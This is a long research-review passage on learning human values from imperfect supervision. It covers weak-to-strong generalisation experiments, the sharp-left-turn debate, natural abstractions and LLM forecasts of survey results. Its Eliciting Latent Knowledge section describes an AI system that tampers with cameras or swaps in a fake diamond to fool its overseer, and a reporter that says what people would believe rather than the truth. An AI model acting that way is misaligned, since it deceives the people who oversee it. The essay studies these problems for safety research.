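The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took roughly ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as common sense, science and ethics. In one ethics set, the model reads a request followed by an excuse and decides whether the excuse is valid. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their supervisors were very weak. Larger students recovered a larger share, and the largest often recovered more than half.

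In the chess task, a model had to find the first move in the solution to a puzzle. Students recovered over 40% of the gap when their supervisor was not much smaller, but almost nothing when it was one of the smallest models. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model did without any labels. Results improved when the small model supervised a slightly larger one, which then supervised a larger one still. This method helped only a little with language tasks and not at all with preferences.

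The preference task is the closest to learning values. To turn a language model into an assistant, developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the assistant on its scores. Burns and colleagues used the comparisons that trained ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. If a supervisor agreed with the human raters 60% of the time and the ceiling was 70%, a typical student would reach about 61%.

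The experimenters improved this result by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, with both better and worse answers included but not labeled. This raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the model that set the ceiling received the same extra training. Stopping the training at the best moment also helped, and together the two changes brought the share to between 30% and 40%. But choosing that moment required the correct labels, which would be missing in the situation the experiment was meant to imitate. Some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have helped the student.

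The "correct" labels in this task were the raters' own choices. A student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict how people currently judge two answers on a screen. The experiment could therefore show at most that a model can recover human judgement from a weak model's poor copy of it, not that it can improve on that judgement.

### When a student ignores mistakes and when it copies them

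Suppose a supervisor labels 100 similar cases that all deserve "yes" and gets 20 of them wrong. If its mistakes are random, the student can't predict which labels will be "no", so the best it can do is give "yes" a probability of 80% every time. If it then picks the more likely answer in each case, it gets all 100 right. But if the supervisor's 20 mistakes are on the longest cases, the student can learn to say "no" to long cases and get only 80 right, even though the supervisor is just as accurate as before.

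Burns and colleagues tested this by making sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes. With random mistakes, students often kept improving throughout training. When the mistakes fell on the longest examples, students quickly learned to copy them.

When the labels came from real small models, the accuracy of a much larger student often rose at first, then fell as the student began to fit its supervisor's errors, before it had seen all the labels even once. Yet larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although the training rewarded copying. It may be hard for large models to reproduce the mistakes of small ones, just as an adult who can read would have trouble predicting which words a six-year-old will misread.

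The most successful method on the language tasks encouraged students to trust themselves. In ordinary training, the target for each example is the supervisor's label. Burns and colleagues replaced it with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own prediction, rose to 0.75 early in training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student predicts "yes", which counts as 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. Training then pushes the student towards "yes", even though the supervisor favours "no". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

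The experimenters had balanced the questions so that about half the right answers were "yes", so the method counted the student as leaning towards "yes" on exactly half the examples in each batch. This made little difference in most cases but a lot in a few. A learner of values would lack a comparable figure, because nobody knows what proportion of the practices that a superhuman system might invent would be acceptable. The method also makes a student more confident in its existing answers, which helps only if those answers are better than the supervisor's.

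A strong model that copies its weak supervisor's mistakes may still have information about the right answers. The experimenters used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to the internal activations of several models. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy on base models and 78% on models already trained on a weak supervisor's labels. Full training on correct labels gave 82%. Training on faulty labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the activations. This is another case where a model's answers understate what someone could learn from it, though fitting the classifier required correct labels.

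### A guarantee and its conditions

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student must beat its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it:

error(student, truth) ≤ error(supervisor, truth) − error(student, supervisor)

Each error is the average squared difference between two sets of numerical answers. The last one, called the *misfit*, measures how far the student's answers remain from the labels it trained on.

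For example, take two descriptions of the merging service. Suppose people who had thought it over would rate the service 5 out of 10 however it was described, but the supervisor's rating depends on the wording. Of two students, only one can represent the difference in wording, so the other has to give both descriptions the same rating.

| | Considered rating | Supervisor | Student blind to the wording | Student that notices the wording |
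|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inherit her memories" | 5 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| "Merge with her" | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Misfit with the supervisor | | | 4 | 0 |

The blind student's best fit to the labels is 6, the average of 8 and 4. Its misfit is 4 and its error is 5 − 4 = 1. The student that detects the wording fits the labels perfectly, so the guarantee gives it no improvement. The extra ability does harm in this example because it lets the student represent what misled its supervisor.

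The proof is geometric. Training picks the function closest to the supervisor's labels from all those the student could learn. If any mixture of two learnable functions is also learnable, these functions form a convex set. The line from the trained student to the supervisor then makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from the trained student to any other function in the set. If the truth is also in the set, the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

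An experimenter can measure misfit without knowing the right answers, and it closely matched the student's gain in Charikar and colleagues' experiments. But misfit is a sign of improvement only if the student can learn something close to the truth. A student that could only give every practice the same rating would disagree with its supervisor a great deal and be useless. The theorem also assumes that every error is measured on the same range of examples, so it guarantees nothing about novel situations.

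Later work relaxed some of the conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, the type of task in most of OpenAI's experiments. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a similar link between misfit and gain without requiring a convex set. It also gives conditions under which a larger student approaches a kind of average over the teachers that might have trained it. Like a majority vote, such an average would keep the errors that the teachers share.

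These results show how large the gain can be but not where the student's better answers come from. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses simple models and finds three possible sources. The first two are in the student's training, which can restrain it from fitting noise, or steer it towards the right kind of solution, better than the teacher's training did. In the third, the student learns from the teacher what the task is and draws on its own pre-training for difficult features that the teacher couldn't represent. A learner would need to do something like the third to use its reading about grief and consent to improve on a hurried grader's view of merging.

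### Why human mistakes may be easier to copy

The weak supervisors in these experiments were small language models, and nobody had trained the students to predict those models' mistakes. Future systems will learn from human writing, as current ones do, and will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Burns and colleagues warned that such a system, when trained on labels from people, might simply output what a person would say, so their own results might be too optimistic.

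To test an extreme case, they added a sentence to every question that presented the supervisor's label as someone's opinion and asked what the student thought. The student could then imitate the supervisor just by repeating the opinion. The average share recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the method that encourages confidence in the student's own answers, it fell from around 80% to under 5%.

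A superhuman learner might be able to infer its grader's opinion even though the question wouldn't state it, since models already predict human text better than people do. In OpenAI's experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. That trend is encouraging, but it might reverse when the supervisors are people, because larger models may be better at predicting human mistakes even though they are worse at predicting a small model's.

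Copying a grader's mistaken opinion is a failure only if the learner is meant to predict what she would endorse on reflection. Being better at imitation therefore helps the learner predict her current judgements, but may make it harder to learn from the same labels what she would endorse on reflection.

The students' pre-training text probably contained much of what they needed to know, at least indirectly, because people discuss science and ethics online. A superhuman system's most useful knowledge may be something no one has written down, and weak labels might not bring it out as easily. The experiment on photographs is somewhat reassuring, because its stronger networks had never seen labels of any kind before they learned from AlexNet's.

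### Replications and limits

Other researchers have repeated the experiments with models that anyone can download. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the language tasks, following an earlier reproduction by Scherlis and colleagues. According to the paper, a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75% because the two have different knowledge, and the teacher's labels add to the student's instead of replacing it.

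If this is right, a student gains less from a supervisor who knows the same things and makes the same mistakes. A student that learned about values from human writing may share many of its graders' blind spots. It could improve on their judgements about chemistry far more than on their judgements about servants.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extends the approach from single labels to sequences of actions, and trains strong models on weaker models' failed attempts as well as their successes. It acknowledges that a strong model may also acquire a weak model's bad aims, but lacked suitable data to test this. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines reward models in the same three-model design, but with preferences that shift between training and testing. It warns that a student's advantage over its supervisor on familiar comparisons may not hold after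 such a shift.

In a related test from its original experiments, OpenAI trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, then tested them on harder ones. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before the training, and sometimes slightly worse, even though the training labels were correct and chess has fixed rules and a known goal.

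### Whether values or capabilities generalise further

These experiments bear on a wider dispute about what happens to a system's values as it becomes more capable. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some AI system would at some point begin to generalise far beyond its training and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expected its capabilities to carry over to these fields but its alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people want, to fail. He called this a "sharp left turn".

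Soares argued that many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, as arithmetic does. A system that learns them can use them almost anywhere. But they don't determine what the system is trying to achieve, and nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its makers intended. Yudkowsky made the same argument in terms of feedback, in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes at length in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. A false belief makes a system's predictions fail, so training corrects it, but if the system's goals match the intended ones in every training case and differ only elsewhere, training produces no error that would correct them.

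Byrnes illustrates the problem with a story about a designer called Ev, who built human beings 100,000 years ago to pass on their genes. Suppose people replace their DNA with a different molecule that can't become cancerous. Ev might be delighted if she cared about inheritance in any chemical form, or appalled if she cared about DNA specifically. She would have built the same humans in either case, because the question had not come up when she designed them. Human inventions keep raising such questions. Byrnes describes these inventions as a distribution shift that people generate for themselves, and he expects an AI system that makes its own discoveries to do the same.

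Beren Millidge took the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), arguing that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. He pointed out that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they help to train. Byrnes, who also summarises this side of the debate, gives the example of a plague engineered to kill enormous numbers of people, which he opposes even though he has no idea how to make one. If people can pass on preferences about things nobody can yet do, a system's knowledge of those preferences could extend well beyond its abilities.

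The two sides partly address different questions. Soares's claim is mainly about what a system pursues, and he wrote in advance that good answers to moral questions would be little evidence either way. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a later post on his side, argues that systems misunderstanding what their supervisors want is not the main obstacle. Millidge's argument is largely about a system's ability to judge outcomes. A system could judge outcomes accurately, as Millidge expects, and still pursue the wrong goals, as Soares fears.

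On prediction alone, Yudkowsky's argument about feedback even favours the learner, because people's reactions can correct a false belief about what they approve of. As with surveys, this works for people's current judgements but not for what they would endorse on reflection. Millidge's argument has a similar limit. The plague is an easy case because it would kill people, and everyone already has a view about that. Merging and Ev's new molecule are harder cases because the outcome itself is difficult to judge.

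In OpenAI's experiments, students recovered over half the gap on many language tasks but only about a tenth on preferences. That difference isn't enough to count the experiments as a win for Soares, because some of the language tasks were about ethics, students also did badly at chess when the gap was large, and extra training on the conversations brought the preference results much closer to the others. Burns and colleagues listed the difference as an open question. Their main tests also used the same kind of examples as the training did, and measured whether answers were correct, not what a system would do with new powers. The experiments therefore don't test a sharp left turn, though they give some support to the idea that imperfect labels can bring out knowledge a model already has, which Millidge's side of the argument depends on.

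Experiments that change the situation after training are a closer test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares two versions of a model that, between pre-training and post-training, read documents chosen to make it behave better or worse. The documents affected behaviour in situations close to the training material, but the difference shrank in less similar ones, and the two versions scored about the same in realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. The study covers one model and one method, and OpenAI presents it as an early negative result.

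Anthropic had more success with a related method, in which developers train a model on a description of its intended behaviour before training it on examples of that behaviour. This substantially reduced harmful actions by models working as agents. Two models trained on identical examples could still generalise to different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions. As Soares would expect, the examples were compatible with more than one set of values, but developers could influence which set a model adopted by explaining the behaviour beforehand.

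## The diamond in the vault and concepts people lack

Two ways of answering a question, like two sets of values, can fit the same training examples. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which one way gives true answers and the other gives the answers that people would believe. The paper was written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make advanced AI systems safe.

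### Two reporters with the same training record

In their example, a diamond sits in a vault full of machinery for stopping burglars. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system runs it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The owner can't follow most of the action sequences, but she can watch the predicted footage and say whether it looks good. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage she would like.

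Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predictor could hardly forecast the footage correctly without representing the fake or the tampering somewhere in its calculations. So the system already contains the information the owner needs.

To get this information, she could train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" She can supply correct answers only for cases she understands, such as a clumsy attempt to block the camera. She has to hope that the reporter keeps giving true answers in cases she doesn't understand.

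At least two reporters would do perfectly in this training. The *direct translator* reports, in the owner's terms, what the predictor's state implies about the diamond. The *human simulator* reports what the owner would conclude from the actions and the predicted footage.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Owner's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
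| A burglar takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A burglar takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | A crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| A burglar swaps it for a perfect fake | A diamond | None she can trust | No | Yes |

The first three rows can't distinguish the reporters, however many similar cases the owner adds. If she mislabels a case, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces her mistake. ARC's *ELK prize results*, from a later contest for solutions, describes two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both.

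One remedy is to have a colleague operate the vault, try to fool the owner, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, and the colleague exploits one that the owner doesn't think of. A simulator of this owner then gives wrong answers, and training penalises it. But a simulator of an owner who checks all hundred weaknesses would match the colleague's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows. Teaching people more physics would help only until the system learned something else that they didn't know. Christiano and colleagues think that training a system to predict how proteins fold, for example, could take far fewer resources than training one to explain it.

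"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a method that works in the worst case, so it rejects any method once it can describe a plausible system for which that method would produce the wrong reporter. Its examples therefore show that a human simulator is possible, not that it is likely.

### Which reporter is easier to learn

When two solutions fit the labels equally well, training may produce the simpler one. The direct translator looks simpler at first, because it needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to the owner's, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how she thinks.

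But the dictionary may get longer as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. Say the human simulator takes a million bits to describe, and stays that size because the owner's mind doesn't change. The direct translator takes 100,000 bits for every level of description between the predictor's concepts and the owner's. The translator is ten times simpler than the simulator if the predictor is one level away, but at fifteen levels it takes 1.5 million bits, and the simulator is simpler. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that describes a room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields. They call the example unrealistic, but they think other mismatches between a system's concepts and people's could have the same effect.

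Christiano and colleagues found favouring reporters that use less computing time more promising than the ideas they had considered before it. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so the translator can reuse that work, while the simulator has to do its own reasoning from the footage. The saving might grow as the predictor does, but they weren't sure that the training cases would be hard enough for it to matter.

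Another idea is to favour reporters that use only the early stages of the predictor's calculation, before it has computed the footage. This can fail if a burglar tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if the tampering will hide the theft. The predictor can then compute that the owner will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether he steals it. Training that favours early stages may therefore produce a reporter that reports what she will believe.

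Learning from human writing could help either reporter. A language model has to learn how people describe the world, which should shorten the translator's dictionary. It also has to learn what people would say, which gives it much of what a human simulator needs. In the weak-to-strong experiments, students readily repeated an opinion the experimenters had attached to the question. Greater ability therefore doesn't determine which reporter a system will learn, but it increases the number of cases where the two would disagree and nobody could tell.

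### Approving a description and approving the facts

The same ambiguity arises if we replace the owner's question about the diamond with "Would people approve of this?" Suppose the company that merges sons with their dying mothers has a leaflet promising that the son will remember his mother's life. The leaflet omits that the scan recovers two thirds of her memories and that software makes up the rest in her style, but a superhuman learner knows this from studying the procedure. Of a hundred people who read the leaflet, 70 approve, but only 20 would if they also knew about the made-up memories.

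One model of people's values predicts 70 and another predicts 20. If people had accurate information in every training case, this is the first case where the two models disagree.

Neither number is a mistake. The first correctly predicts how people judge the leaflet now, which is all a survey would measure. A model that predicts surveys well may therefore still fail to predict what people would think if they knew the facts. Researchers could test this by telling only half of the respondents an important fact, but like the colleague in the vault, they could only use facts they knew themselves. Even a correct prediction of the second number falls short of reflective endorsement, because it accounts for only one more fact.

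"If they knew the facts" is also less definite than "Is the diamond there?", a problem Armstrong discusses in *Value generalisation theory of change*. A list of the future positions of atoms would be accurate but would mean nothing to anyone. Somebody has to summarise it and decide which details matter, such as whether to mention the suffering of insects. People should also be free from coercion when they answer, but that condition is also unclear. "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" puts enormous pressure on a parent. People would want an AI system to say it if it were true, but not if the system had created the danger.

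The leaflet raises the same problem on a smaller scale. An honest summary might say that the software "invents" the missing memories, or that it "restores" them, as a conservator restores a damaged fresco. Both words describe the same procedure, but people might approve of one much more readily than the other. Armstrong thinks uncoerced feedback from a reliably informed person is a meaningful idea, that nobody can define it formally, and that some ways of getting it are clearly much worse than others.

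### When familiar concepts come apart

An *ontology* is the set of concepts a person or system uses to describe the world. In its report, ARC said the core difficulty was mapping between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

Translating the predictor's representation into the owner's concepts can be easy. The owner may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a burglar's bag or out of the country, while the predictor represents what occupies each point in space. A simple program could search those points for the diamond and choose the matching description. Christiano and colleagues limited their problem to questions like where the diamond is, which have a clear answer that people can understand.

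They were more worried about systems whose concepts people wouldn't recognise as concepts at all. They also imagined a system that makes long-term predictions from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to any individual's beliefs or preferences. It might accurately predict how many families will choose merging, yet have nothing in its calculations that corresponds to one son's consent.

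Even a perfect translation might not be enough for merging, because the human concepts themselves may not fit the situation.

| Question | In familiar cases | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mother dead? | Her body has died, and nobody remembers her life as their own | Her body has died, but her son remembers her life as his own |
| Did someone reveal the sister's secret? | One person told it and another learned it | Nobody told the son, but he remembers hearing it |
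| Did the son consent? | The person who agreed is the person who lives with the result | The person who lives with the result is partly someone else |

A learner could know exactly which memories are in the son's brain and how he will behave, and still not know whether to call his mother dead. In the cases the authors wrote about, the features in the middle column went together, so the authors never had to decide which ones mattered.

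Armstrong calls this *model splintering*. People define goals such as saving lives using the features of a model of the world, and these goals may no longer be well defined when a new model replaces it. *Concept Extrapolation*, a collection of his posts, gives the extreme example of defining human beings in terms of quantum fields. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he points out that physicists' concept of energy after relativity isn't identical to the earlier one but clearly continues it.

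Something similar happened to the concept of death. For most of history, a person's heart, breathing and brain stopped within minutes of each other. Ventilators made it possible to keep the heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and many countries decided that a person in that state is dead. Doctors could measure brain activity, but they couldn't determine from measurements alone which of these functions the word "dead" should depend on.

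### Natural abstractions

Wentworth has given an influential reason to expect a learner's concepts to resemble people's. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different learners will find the same concepts useful because of how the world is organised. Both people and image classifiers, for example, have something like a concept of a tree, and neither seems to have a concept covering only heads and thumbs. A learner that knows something is a tree can predict a lot about its shape, its growth and what happens when it burns. Grouping heads with thumbs would help it predict little beyond what it could predict using the separate concepts.

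His essay *Alignment By Default* asks whether a sufficiently powerful learner would pick up human values in this way. People's values affect much of what happens on Earth, so they should be a useful summary for a learner that predicts events there. Wentworth put the chance at about 10% that ordinary progress in deep learning would produce an aligned system without special effort. Alignment requires more than accurate prediction, so this figure isn't an estimate of how likely a learner is to understand human values.

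Greater ability should help a learner find such concepts, but only up to a point. A system with enough computing power to simulate every brain in detail could predict what people do without a concept of values. No foreseeable system comes close to that, so this limits the argument more in principle than in practice.

In a later discussion, Wentworth distinguished human values from the things people care about. He thought it at least 85% likely that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He was less certain that the values themselves are. A learner might therefore share people's concepts of pain, memory and kinship without giving those things the same importance as people do.

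Merging creates a further problem. "Person" is a useful concept largely because one body usually goes with one set of memories and one set of promises, and merging breaks these regularities. Two learners could agree about everyone who has ever lived and still disagree about the merged son. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that a world with many merged people would have new regularities, which its residents and a capable learner would both discover. They might then share a concept of a merged person, but the learner would still have to predict which of the rights people have now the residents would give to a merged person.

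### Do more capable models share more concepts?

A learner that groups things as people do should need fewer examples to learn their values. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using written descriptions of actions. They asked people to judge the morality of the actions and rate how similar the actions were to each other, and collected similarity ratings from several language models. They then simulated learners that used the models' similarity ratings, which stayed fixed during learning. A learner made up to 1,000 choices, each from ten actions drawn at random from a set of 50, and received a noisy moral score after each choice.

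Learners with more human-like ideas of similarity learned faster, chose fewer harmful actions and did better on actions they hadn't seen. The result held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

The paper's theory explains why similarity matters. In a simplified case with two familiar actions and one new one, the learner estimates the value of the new action as

c_new × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c_old)

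Here y₁ and y₂ are the known values of the familiar actions, c_old is their similarity to each other, and c_new is the similarity of the new action to each of them. Suppose both familiar actions have a value of 5, on a scale where 0 is neutral, with c_old at 0.6 and c_new at 0.8. The estimate is then 0.8 × 10 / 1.6 = 5. A learner that puts c_new 0.2 too low gets 3.75, while one that puts c_old 0.2 too low gets about 5.7. The first error is larger, and Wynn and colleagues find more generally that misjudging how a new case resembles the old ones does more harm than misjudging how the old ones resemble each other. In a novel situation, the authors' text also provides the least information about how the new case resembles the old ones.

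Wynn and colleagues note that many models don't naturally learn human-like representations. More capable models might learn them. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which predicts that as models improve, they will represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if human brains share this representation, models should also become more similar to brains as they improve. Larger models' surprisal predicts brain scans less well, which seems to count against this, but surprisal doesn't measure how a model represents a word's meaning.

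Newer work disputes how much models converge. Researchers can compare two models by checking whether they place the same items close together. If three of the five words nearest to "grief" are the same in both, the overlap for that word is 60%. They can also compare the whole arrangement of items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making models larger can raise these scores even when the models haven't become more alike. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling how items were matched between the two models. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. Models still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

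Whether models converge in the overall arrangement is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that survived the correction differ from those that didn't in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction itself may have made the convergence disappear. Researchers often compare many layers of two models and keep the highest score, and correcting that maximum can remove the growth in similarity.

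Agreement about a concept's neighbours might not be enough for learning values. Suppose two models both place merging near inheritance, organ donation, reading someone's private letters and brainwashing, and people approve of these at rates of 90%, 80%, 20% and 0%. Each model predicts approval of merging by averaging the four rates, giving more weight to closer neighbours. One model uses weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and predicts 70% approval. The other uses the reverse weights and predicts 25%, so the models differ on whether most people would approve.

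*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that models may converge because they pick up the same misleading correlations, not because they have discovered how the world is. Even convergence that came only from shared human text could help predict people's judgements, since that text records how people group familiar things. It would be weaker evidence about merging, because models that learned from the same text could all extend those groupings in the same wrong way.

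### Extending a concept as people would

Armstrong is pessimistic about learners' ability to extend concepts correctly, a skill he calls *value generalisation*. A system can test whether a factual concept improves its predictions and drop the concept if it doesn't, as a physicist can drop the ether after finding a better theory. But people wouldn't want a system to drop "human" from its values because it could predict events better in terms of atoms. Some concept has to replace "human", and no measurement shows which one. Armstrong therefore expects that a system won't get better at value generalisation just by learning more about the world.

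Armstrong thinks that people do this largely by instinct, and that current language models can't. In his view, they are good at weighing considerations that have already been stated, but poor at noticing when a description leaves out the important one. He tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a disguised version of an old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. His prompt described the chicken only as a small, pale, slightly stupid fellow whom somebody had grabbed by the neck. The model noticed the resemblance to the story but still assumed the fellow was human.

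This example is weak evidence about what models can't do, because it is one prompt with deliberately misleading wording, and anyone who was there would have seen a chicken. It does show how much a judgement can depend on who wrote the description, as with the company's leaflet. Armstrong's general argument is weaker for people's current judgements, which surveys can check, and stronger where people can't understand the situation well enough to answer or haven't yet decided what they think.

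Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* is more hopeful about prediction. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, compares extending a concept to the way philosophers propose an account of knowledge or right action, try it on strange cases, and revise the account or their intuitions until the two fit. He suspects there is often no objectively correct way to extend a concept, for instance when deciding whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. People may still want a system to extend concepts their way, though their way is complicated and they can't fully describe it.

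If he is right, a learner can't work out the answer from logic and physics alone. But how people extend their concepts is a fact about people, which a superhuman learner should be good at learning. Carlsmith expects superintelligent systems to understand human-like philosophy far better than people do, and he thinks the main difficulty is getting them to use it. He also accepts that different people might extend the same concept differently even after reflection, in which case a learner would have to predict several answers.

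Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* considers how closely a learner's concepts have to match people's. It responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that AI systems will develop strange drives with catastrophic results. Carlsmith finds it plausible that their motivations will be strange, but he points out that models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training, whereas natural selection couldn't aim people at genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it until recently. He also argues that a system's motivations need only produce safe behaviour in the situations it actually meets. Image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though pictures designed to fool them lead to mistakes no person would make. Similarly, a system with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", might act honestly whenever it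 matters.

Carlsmith's essay is about what systems pursue, but the same standard could apply to prediction, so a learner wouldn't need to agree with people about every imaginable case. Carlsmith adds that unclear cases often matter less. Someone who values life doesn't need to worry much about whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive, because whatever makes its status unclear may also make the pattern less valuable.

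This reassurance doesn't work for merging, where it is unclear whether the mother survives and her life may depend on the answer. Carlsmith gives manipulation as an example of an unclear case with high stakes. Advanced systems will be able to influence people in ways they don't understand, so a system would have to extend the concept of manipulation correctly to cases that people can't check.

To predict what people would approve of if they understood merging, a learner also has to decide how they would come to understand it. The company might invite doubters to spend a weekend with a merged son who is content, cooks his mother's recipes, and tells them truthfully that he no longer misses her. Afterward, most of them approve. They have learned something true about merging, but the company chose which son they met, and the authors have no settled view about whether it informed its guests or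 manipulated them.

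## Forecasting how people respond to questions nobody has published

A researcher can ask people a new question and compare their answers with a model's forecast. This is a fair test of whether the model can predict current judgement, as long as it hasn't already read the answers.

Early tests of moral prediction stayed close to their training material. ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 short examples that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, asked models to judge things like whether an excuse was reasonable. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, recount two later steps. Delphi, a model trained on crowdsourced moral judgements, did better than GPT-4 but inherited cultural biases from its training data. Then in 2023, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's ratings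 and found a correlation of 0.95. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that neither helps predict the other in this way.)

### Contamination

Dillion and colleagues took their scenarios from published psychology studies, so GPT-3.5's training data may have included some of them, perhaps along with people's ratings. This is called *contamination*. With a contaminated test, we can't tell whether a model is predicting people's answers or reproducing memorized ones, and it would have no memorized answers to reproduce in a novel situation.

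One way to check for contamination is to give a model false information and see whether its predictions change. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* tested four models on 125 countries. The models used facts about each country, such as national income and people's own willingness to act, to predict how people there see others' support for climate action. The experimenters then swapped high and low values of willingness. A model that simply recalled each country's survey result would have made the same predictions after the swap, but all four became less accurate, so they were using the prompt at least in part. GPT's average error rose from 13.2 to 18.5 percentage points, and Claude's from 5.4 to 6.2. The correlation between predictions and real results fell from 0.47 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.06 for Llama. Claude may have relied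 more on what it had learned about each country in training, though this could be general knowledge and not a memorised survey.

Questions that nobody has answered yet are safer to use. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 forecast the average answers to newly written questions months before anyone answered them.

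### Seventy survey experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind for a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments with a total of 105,165 participants, recruited in nationally representative US samples. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message, others don't, and everyone answers the same question. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the message's *treatment effect*. The 70 experiments measured 476 of these effects.

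The researchers gave GPT-4 an imaginary participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics, then a message and a question, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many imaginary participants and calculated the treatment effects as they would for real participants. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85, making GPT-4 at least as accurate as human forecasters. For studies that were still unpublished, and so couldn't have been in GPT-4's training text, the correlation was 0.90.

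If GPT-4 had mostly been recalling published results, its accuracy should have dropped on the unpublished studies. The higher correlation for those studies doesn't show that they are easier to predict, because the two sets contain different experiments, and correlations tend to be higher when the effects vary more in size.

A later version, led by Ashokkumar, appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out in a commentary that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as big as the real ones. The German newspaper taz said in its report on the study, *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, that human forecasters exaggerate in the same way. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with theirs worked better than using either alone.

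A correlation doesn't detect this kind of error. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is 1, although every forecast is twice too large. This is harmless if someone only wants to know which message works best. But suppose 46% of people would allow merging, and a promise of stricter consent rules would add 3 points. A model that predicts 6 points would forecast a majority of 52% in favour, when the true figure would be 49%.

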